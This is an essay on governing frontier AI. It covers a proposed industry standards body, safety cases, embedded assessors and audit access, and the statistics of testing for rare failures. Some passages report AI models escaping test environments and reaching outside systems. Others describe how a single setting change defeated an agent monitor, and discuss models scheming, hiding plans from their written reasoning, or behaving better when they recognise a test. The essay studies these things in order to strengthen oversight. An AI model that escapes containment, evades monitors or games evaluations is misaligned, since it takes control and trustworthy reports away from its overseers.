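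OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says its standards would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

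A shared testing standard would improve on separate frameworks because every member would face the same test and outsiders could compare the results. Certified auditors could be useful in Illinois, which will need people able to audit frontier developers from 2028. Because SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices", Californian developers might have to explain how they approach the new body's standards even if no legislature had endorsed those standards.

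The companies haven't said how the Authority would enforce anything, and comparing it to FINRA makes it look stronger than it would be. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, which can fine or expel it. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. A voluntary AI body would have none of this, so a member told to delay a profitable model could presumably leave.

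Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but argues that it can't replace public oversight. Bill Gates has also called self-regulation insufficient for AI, according to Stan. In *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against an industry standards body. Without Meta, the Authority's standards would leave out one of the largest American developers.

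The three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they don't appear to have announced a launch or published a draft standard.

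## The case for requiring a safety argument that combines tests and audits

A developer can publish a safety framework and follow it fully without showing that its models are safe enough. A standard could also require an argument that they are. The developer would state a claim about its model, break that claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each and submit the argument to an independent reviewer. The developer could choose its own methods, provided it could defend them.

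Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). It now also requires them for offshore oil and gas installations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most capable AI models, because developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

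### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a developer sells an agent that writes and runs code inside its customers' companies. A separate program, the monitor, reads the agent's reasoning and commands and can block the commands. The developer's main claim is that the agent will damage a customer's files or systems in no more than 1 in 100,000 tasks. The developer might support this with four smaller claims.

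| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts something destructive in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks | A test on simulated tasks | The agent behaves better when it recognises a test |
| The monitor blocks at least 99% of these attempts | A test with planted attempts | Real attempts are harder to spot than planted ones |
| The developer never rewarded or penalised the agent for its written reasoning | An audit of the training system | The auditor sees a different grader from the one the developer used |
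| If the damage rate exceeds the limit, the developer finds out within a day and withdraws the agent | Monitoring after release, plus a practice withdrawal | Customers don't notice the damage or don't report it |

The monitor lets through at most 1 attempt in 100, so the first two claims together give 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000. But this calculation holds only if the monitor catches the agent's own attempts as reliably as the planted ones. In a safety case, the developer has to write down an assumption like this, called a warrant, and also list and answer the defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. The developer can use the audit to answer one defeater, the possibility that training taught the agent to leave its plans out of its reasoning.

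Monitoring can check the main claim more directly than any pre-release test. If customers run 10 million tasks a month, the limit allows 100 damaging incidents, enough to estimate the rate if customers report them. For a harm that might happen once in ten years, monitoring would have to track near misses instead.

A developer can start a safety case long before it has a product. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes one for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, which is deciding whether to fund more work. The case's conclusion is therefore that someone could later show the agent is safe to deploy, not that it is safe already, and it depends on the company building the specified controls and the evidence turning out as hoped.

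### What the standard would make compulsory

A standard based on this idea would have "shall" requirements for the form of the argument, the topics it covers and the independence of the reviewer. For example, the developer shall define the harm it is trying to prevent, describe the system and its users, and support every claim with evidence or smaller claims. The argument shall address misuse, access to tools and later updates. The reviewer shall not have worked on the model or be paid according to the verdict. The developer would still choose its own tests and training techniques.

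An assessor can check each of these provisions, but none of them ensures that the argument is good. Adding "the argument shall be convincing" wouldn't solve this, because "convincing" is as subjective as "sufficiently strong". The standard can instead require an independent reviewer to accept the argument before release. An assessor can easily verify that the reviewer accepted it, but the hardest judgement is still left to the reviewer.

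### UL 4600 and self-driving cars

Self-driving cars already have a standard of this kind. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard's 281 pages deal with the quality of the company's safety argument. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the standard's development, told the publication.

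UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2020) requires a safety case built from claims and gives long lists of topics, called prompts, for the company to consider. Some prompts are mandatory, but a company can skip others if it records a good reason. For instance, a prompt about detecting pedestrians would apply both to a car that uses only cameras and to one that also uses laser sensors, and each car's maker would answer with its own evidence.

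The lists help prevent omissions, a common weakness of safety arguments, but they can't cover everything. In UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the scope of the 2023 edition describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to add their own items.

UL 4600 also sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. A company can therefore conform to it with a complete, well-organised argument that its car meets a safety target the public would reject.

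### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Under UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The parallel Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

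Both versions combine several kinds of evidence. The manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the vehicle from design to retirement, and UN News (2026) reports that this system must be audited. An auditor might ask how the manufacturer decides that a software update is safe to install, then follow one update through the company's records.

The manufacturer must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. On a track, engineers can use a dummy to safely recreate a child running out from behind a parked van. In simulation, they can repeat the scene thousands of times with different speeds, light and rain. Real traffic can produce situations that nobody thought to simulate. The simulator has to meet credibility criteria too, so the company might show that simulated braking distances match those on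 the track.

The safety case combines all this into an argument that the system can drive safely. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after approval and report safety problems. A pattern of near misses at roundabouts could then show that part of the original argument was wrong.

The system as a whole has no equivalent of the helmet's 300 g limit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the management system, safety case and monitoring. The final amendments to Regulation No. 185 that GlobalAutoRegs describes mostly changed numbering, references and punctuation, so this approach appears to have survived. One reason for the approach is that nobody could drive enough test miles to prove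 directly that a car is safe.

But unlike UL 4600, the UN rules set a target. The system must not pose an unreasonable risk, which the January draft explained as performing "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. So governments chose the main claim that the manufacturer has to argue for.

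### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI has begun to adopt a similar approach for its own models. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

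OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the stages in detail. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review examines both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

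The safety argument has to change at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training alone can yet make a model reliably safe. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI can no longer rely on isolation. It tests the model's behaviour first, adds filters against misuse and keeps monitoring the model. After public release, it also investigates suspicious users across several accounts.

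An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither is an independent reviewer, though four outside organisations began assessing OpenAI's work from inside the company that month, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

One of OpenAI's safeguards would make a good conformance test. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the company has built a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to add a way to stop the job. The delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

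A standard could set 35 seconds as the pass mark for an unannounced shutdown drill, which would make a rule about the company's internal practice measurable. But a limit that starts at the halt order wouldn't cover the time spent deciding to give it. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. Most of that time probably went on working out what had happened and deciding what to do, so the standard could add a second limit that runs from the first alert. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

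### Arguments written to persuade

The developer writes the safety case, picks the evidence and usually wants to release the model, so it has an incentive to make a weak case sound strong. Safety engineers call the worst result "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

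Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence from the first design decisions onward. They think many AI safety cases start too late, when the developer can argue only that its tests found nothing alarming. Aircraft engine makers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but their safety argument also depends on years of design decisions.

An independent reviewer can also try to prove the developer wrong. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which examines a case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. It argued that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to hide its actions as well as the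 best humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

The reviewers looked for severe harm that hadn't required stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. An AI with permission to send out such an update might cause the same damage without being especially stealthy, so DeepMind's test of stealth wouldn't rule out such harm.

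They also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. One of their main objections was that DeepMind had relied on tests of the product without evidence about how the organisation managed safety. A standard that required both tests and audits would address that gap.

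DeepMind may have meant the case as research, while the reviewers judged it as the basis for a release, which is a stricter standard. Even so, the reviewers could find these faults only because DeepMind had written down its reasoning, including the assumption about stealth, which a table of test scores would have left out.

Reviews like this are slow. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four months of full-time work for one person, and completed only one round of comments. The reviewers think closer contact would have let them send the case back early and ask for the missing information. Starting the review during training would also help, especially for companies that release a new model every few months.

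### Reviewers without a yardstick

DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Another team could have chosen a different threshold and reached a different verdict. The reviewers also cited a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, which is below their own financial threshold.

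DeepMind had also limited its claim to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The risk could be very different in the two cases.

A standard could prevent some of this by requiring definitions before the review starts. Regulators can also publish guidance. The UN forum's working group on automated vehicles has drafted a document to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the driving rules consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft covers safety cases, simulators and monitoring, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that it adds no new obligations.

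Some AI researchers would go further and turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. They are right about arguments that depend on one company's system. But if every reviewer accepts the same way of testing a halt order, requiring the next company to invent another would waste time.

Self-driving cars will still be easier to judge than AI models, because people know roughly how well a careful driver drives. "As careful as a competent software engineer" might work as a target for a coding agent, but a chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people has no obvious human equivalent.

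### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk will remain however good the safety argument is, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. British safety regulators require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company should probably buy a $1 million filter that would halve the chance of a serious accident, but it could refuse a $500 million filter that would make almost no difference.

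This is harder to apply to the worst AI risks. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm might count as infinite, and no reduction in probability would change the result of the calculation. The developer would also be accepting a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that a government could set the limit instead of the developer. It could choose the main claim, as governments did for driverless vehicles, and leave the developer to argue that its model satisfies that claim. The limit would still be a political choice, but the public could at least see what it was.

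The supporting evidence may have to stay secret, particularly if it concerns training. Barrett and colleagues would let a developer withhold such evidence from the public if the developer disclosed that it existed and explained its role in the argument. Where possible, trusted reviewers would see the evidence itself under controlled access.

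## The case for showing assessors what the public cannot see

Financial auditors routinely read records that their clients would never publish. An auditor can see what a company pays each supplier, check a sample of invoices and publish a short opinion on the accounts without revealing the prices to competitors. People who want something similar for AI think the choice between testing the finished model and writing rules about the developer's process is partly false, because it assumes that a secret training method must be kept from everyone. If an assessor can examine the method in confidence, a standard can include training requirements that the assessor can check.

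Much of this view goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss failures they don't think to look for. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. A tester who never guesses the phrase will miss the problem, but an auditor with the training data could search for the examples that taught the model this behavior. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to see the model's internals and the developer's code, data, documentation and test results.

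### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, the assessor sends queries and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each word. With white-box access, the assessor can examine the whole model and retrain it.

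Even seeing only a model's word probabilities can save an assessor many queries. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one particular dangerous instruction, an assessor limited to queries would have to ask about 10,000 times to expect to see it once. An assessor with the probabilities can calculate the chance directly, at least for wording chosen in advance. Being able to retrain the model also helps, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a lot of information about them. An assessor can find out how much by training it to stop refusing.

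To find out how the developer made the model, the assessor also needs documents, staff and training records.

| What the assessor can use | What it can establish | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The model can do something dangerous, or breaks a limit too often | The model has no bad behaviour that the queries failed to draw out |
| Model internals | The model has an ability it normally hides or refuses to use | How the model came to be like this |
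| Documents | What the developer planned, tested and decided | Staff did what the documents describe |
| Interviews with staff | Where practice differs from the documents | Staff remember correctly and speak freely |
| Training records and live systems | Which data and rewards the developer used, and whether its safeguards work | The records are complete and belong to the released model |

The length of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks.

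### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey this.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best existing practice when they wrote in January 2026, for all frontier developers. At this level, the auditor mostly examines one system and relies heavily on what the company provides. The audit could rule out, for instance, that the company had badly misreported a model's test scores, as long as the company had supplied the right model.

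"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2) as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. At this level, the auditor sees more confidential information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation. The auditor might discover, for example, that a company whose released model behaves well is running a more capable one internally with hardly any monitoring.

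An AAL-3 auditor takes even less for granted and examines the full range of systems, procedures and risks. But a company determined to hide something could presumably still succeed, because Brundage and colleagues say that only at AAL-4 can auditors rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommend research and pilots to make them so. The comparison with financial audit suggests why these levels are hard to reach. A financial auditor who doubts a company's bank balance can ask the bank, but nobody outside an AI company holds a second copy of its training records. An AI auditor therefore has trouble confirming that the records are complete or that the company hasn't trained another model on other chips. Cryptographic proofs might eventually help auditors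 confirm some of this.

They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A helmet's certificate can last for years because the helmet stays the same, but a developer can change a model or its monitoring within days of the audit.

### Assessors inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the finished model comes too late for incidents during development, such as the Hugging Face attack.

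*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, argues for putting assessors inside the company. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar safety work.

The first one took place in March 2026, when one person from the evaluator METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely to cover that traffic. No test of the model would have revealed this flaw, and METR thought it was very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

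That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly use the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to stay in place continuously and examine at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and how its models behave throughout training. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

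One of their recommendations would make a good "shall" provision. The developer would give assessors whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it would explain the reason. A regulator could check compliance by comparing the list of requests with the list of replies, without reading any secrets.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" soon after. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

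#### Anthropic and METR

Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it can require redactions. METR has more freedom than assessors had under the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

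The work soon showed what confidential access can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called more than two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a possibility that readers of the public version could easily have missed.

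METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of this access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could tell readers this and describe what was missing. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent assessor might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders cannot check.

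#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). One of the claims they will examine is that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls. Another is that a model's written reasoning would reveal an attempt to do so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise of access to training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. With enough of these records, an assessor could check whether a developer had followed a rule against penalising written reasoning.

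METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

The fourth organisation is Transluce, a non-profit research lab that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

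In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said OpenAI's arrangements for embedded assessors fell far short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

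The restriction on conversations could matter a lot. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who knows of a problem that left no record may be unable to get it into the report. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### When developers think outside assessment is useful

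The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, takes a more cautious view. It says outside assessors can confirm the developer's own work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum considers them most valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous capability threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when a subject is highly specialised or classified.

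Checking a test can take fewer resources than repeating it. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained one to be dangerous so that it could estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this. According to OpenAI, assessors instead reviewed the method and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

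The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges weaknesses in such reviews. Documents describe how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works under stress, and secrecy can make exact replication impossible. These are good reasons to let assessors examine the live system. Yet the Forum lets the developer decide when to bring in assessors and how much to show them, and a developer that doesn't think it has a problem may not bring in any. The Forum's report came out a year before the Hugging Face attack, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more than it describes.

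### What the law already allows

European officials can already demand to see much of what developers keep from the public. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, while the public gets only a summary of the training content. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, where the data came from, how the provider selected and filtered it, and how much computing power the training used.

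Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. For an evaluation, it can ask for access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

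A notified body assessing a high-risk system can see the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have failed. Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so these powers will apply to relatively few products.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials, notified bodies and others who apply it to protect trade secrets, including source code. Under European law, developers can therefore disclose information to an assessor while keeping it secret from the public. The rules are less clear for evaluators that developers hire themselves. The EU's Code of Practice calls for them to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that this could range from queries for a minor update to white-box access for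 a large jump in capability.

In the United States, giving assessors access is mostly voluntary for developers, even under California's SB 53. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, under agreements with the main developers, according to Tom's Hardware.

Even an official with every document may not notice which entries reflect a developer's choices. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success at it. That choice is cautious because it risks overestimating the danger, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a score that makes its model look much safer. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where such choices arise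 and require every developer to explain the choices it made.

### Leaks, payment and too few experts

Developers worry that assessors will leak what they learn. An assessor may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety, or later work for a competitor. Even small disclosures can matter. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture. Assessors are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

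Working on site removes some of this risk, because the developer doesn't have to send login details or provide model access over the internet. Other industries have useful precedents. In American patent cases, experts may have to read a rival's source code on a secured computer, with every visit logged and no copies removed. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors under strict enough rules could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

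Independence is harder to secure. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, whatever they find, but they may still want repeat business. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and equipment. The prospect of being acquired could also compromise an assessor's independence. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned the offer down.

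*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, without qualification. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has. However, METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. So these ties don't prevent criticism, but nobody knows what would happen if METR's findings threatened a major release.

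A law could make access compulsory, so that a developer couldn't end an assessment it disliked. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

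There are also very few people who can do this work. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each embedded team takes experts away from other testing. Paid work should attract more people over time, and organisations can pool their specialists, but Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which leaves little time to train new people.

More experts would still need something definite to check. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules, but METR had no comparable rules for deciding how worried to be about Anthropic's research speed. Most of METR's best evidence is now redacted, so other researchers can't learn much from how it decided.

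Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes, as a partial answer, that assessors verify or refute specific claims by the developer. A standard could specify some of these claims in advance. If the developer claims that the grader never saw the model's written reasoning, an assessor can answer yes or no, and the public can understand the answer without seeing the grader. But confidential access doesn't make a claim like "the risk is low" much easier to turn into a requirement.

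## How much a passed test says about rare failures

All five approaches rely on tests, if only as evidence in a safety argument or as something for an auditor to check. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 12,000 dangerous requests and it handles every one safely. The chatbot may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for 12,000 requests to reveal it. We can't tell from the results which is true, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

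### The limit after a clean test

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one request. Assume that the trials are independent and that the tester draws them at random from the requests that matter. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5 per cent for some value of *p*, the tester can reject that value with 95 per cent confidence. The highest value the tester can't reject is the solution of

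(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 12,000 trials without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 3/12,000, or one in 4,000. If users sent the chatbot 10 million similar requests a day, it could fail on up to 2,500 of them. The true number may be much lower, but 12,000 trials are too few to show that.

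| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 10 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this arithmetic both to defend and to criticise safety tests. A model that failed once in 100 requests would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of completing AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, without a failure. A clean result is therefore good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that failed once in 10,000 requests would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean result. Even on the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts, that model would have about an 80 per cent chance.

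12,000 prompts are rarely 12,000 independent trials. Testers often write a few hundred templates and paraphrase each one many times, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle another. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 12,000 prompts count as about 3,500 independent trials, and the limit rises from one in 4,000 to roughly one in 1,200.

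Rerunning the same prompts doesn't help much if the failures are concentrated in a few of them. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7 per cent of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three attempts. A few pairs produced most of the failures, and several failed all three times. A tester who happened to omit those prompts would have reported that the models were much safer.

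### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

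Butler and Finelli also asked whether a developer could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

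They proved a narrower claim than their title suggests. Testing software from the outside can't demonstrate this level of reliability in any practical amount of time, but the software may still be reliable. They also found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that a tester can run quickly. If a system received one input a day and a tester could run ten a second, the same demonstration would take 1.3 years. A chatbot is closer to this exception than a flight controller is, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for users.

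*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers evidence from backup systems and good engineering practice as well as from testing. It shows how each kind runs into limits as the target gets stricter. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but for some real systems that claim would still fall short of the target by several orders of magnitude. Regulators could then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence or set a less demanding target.

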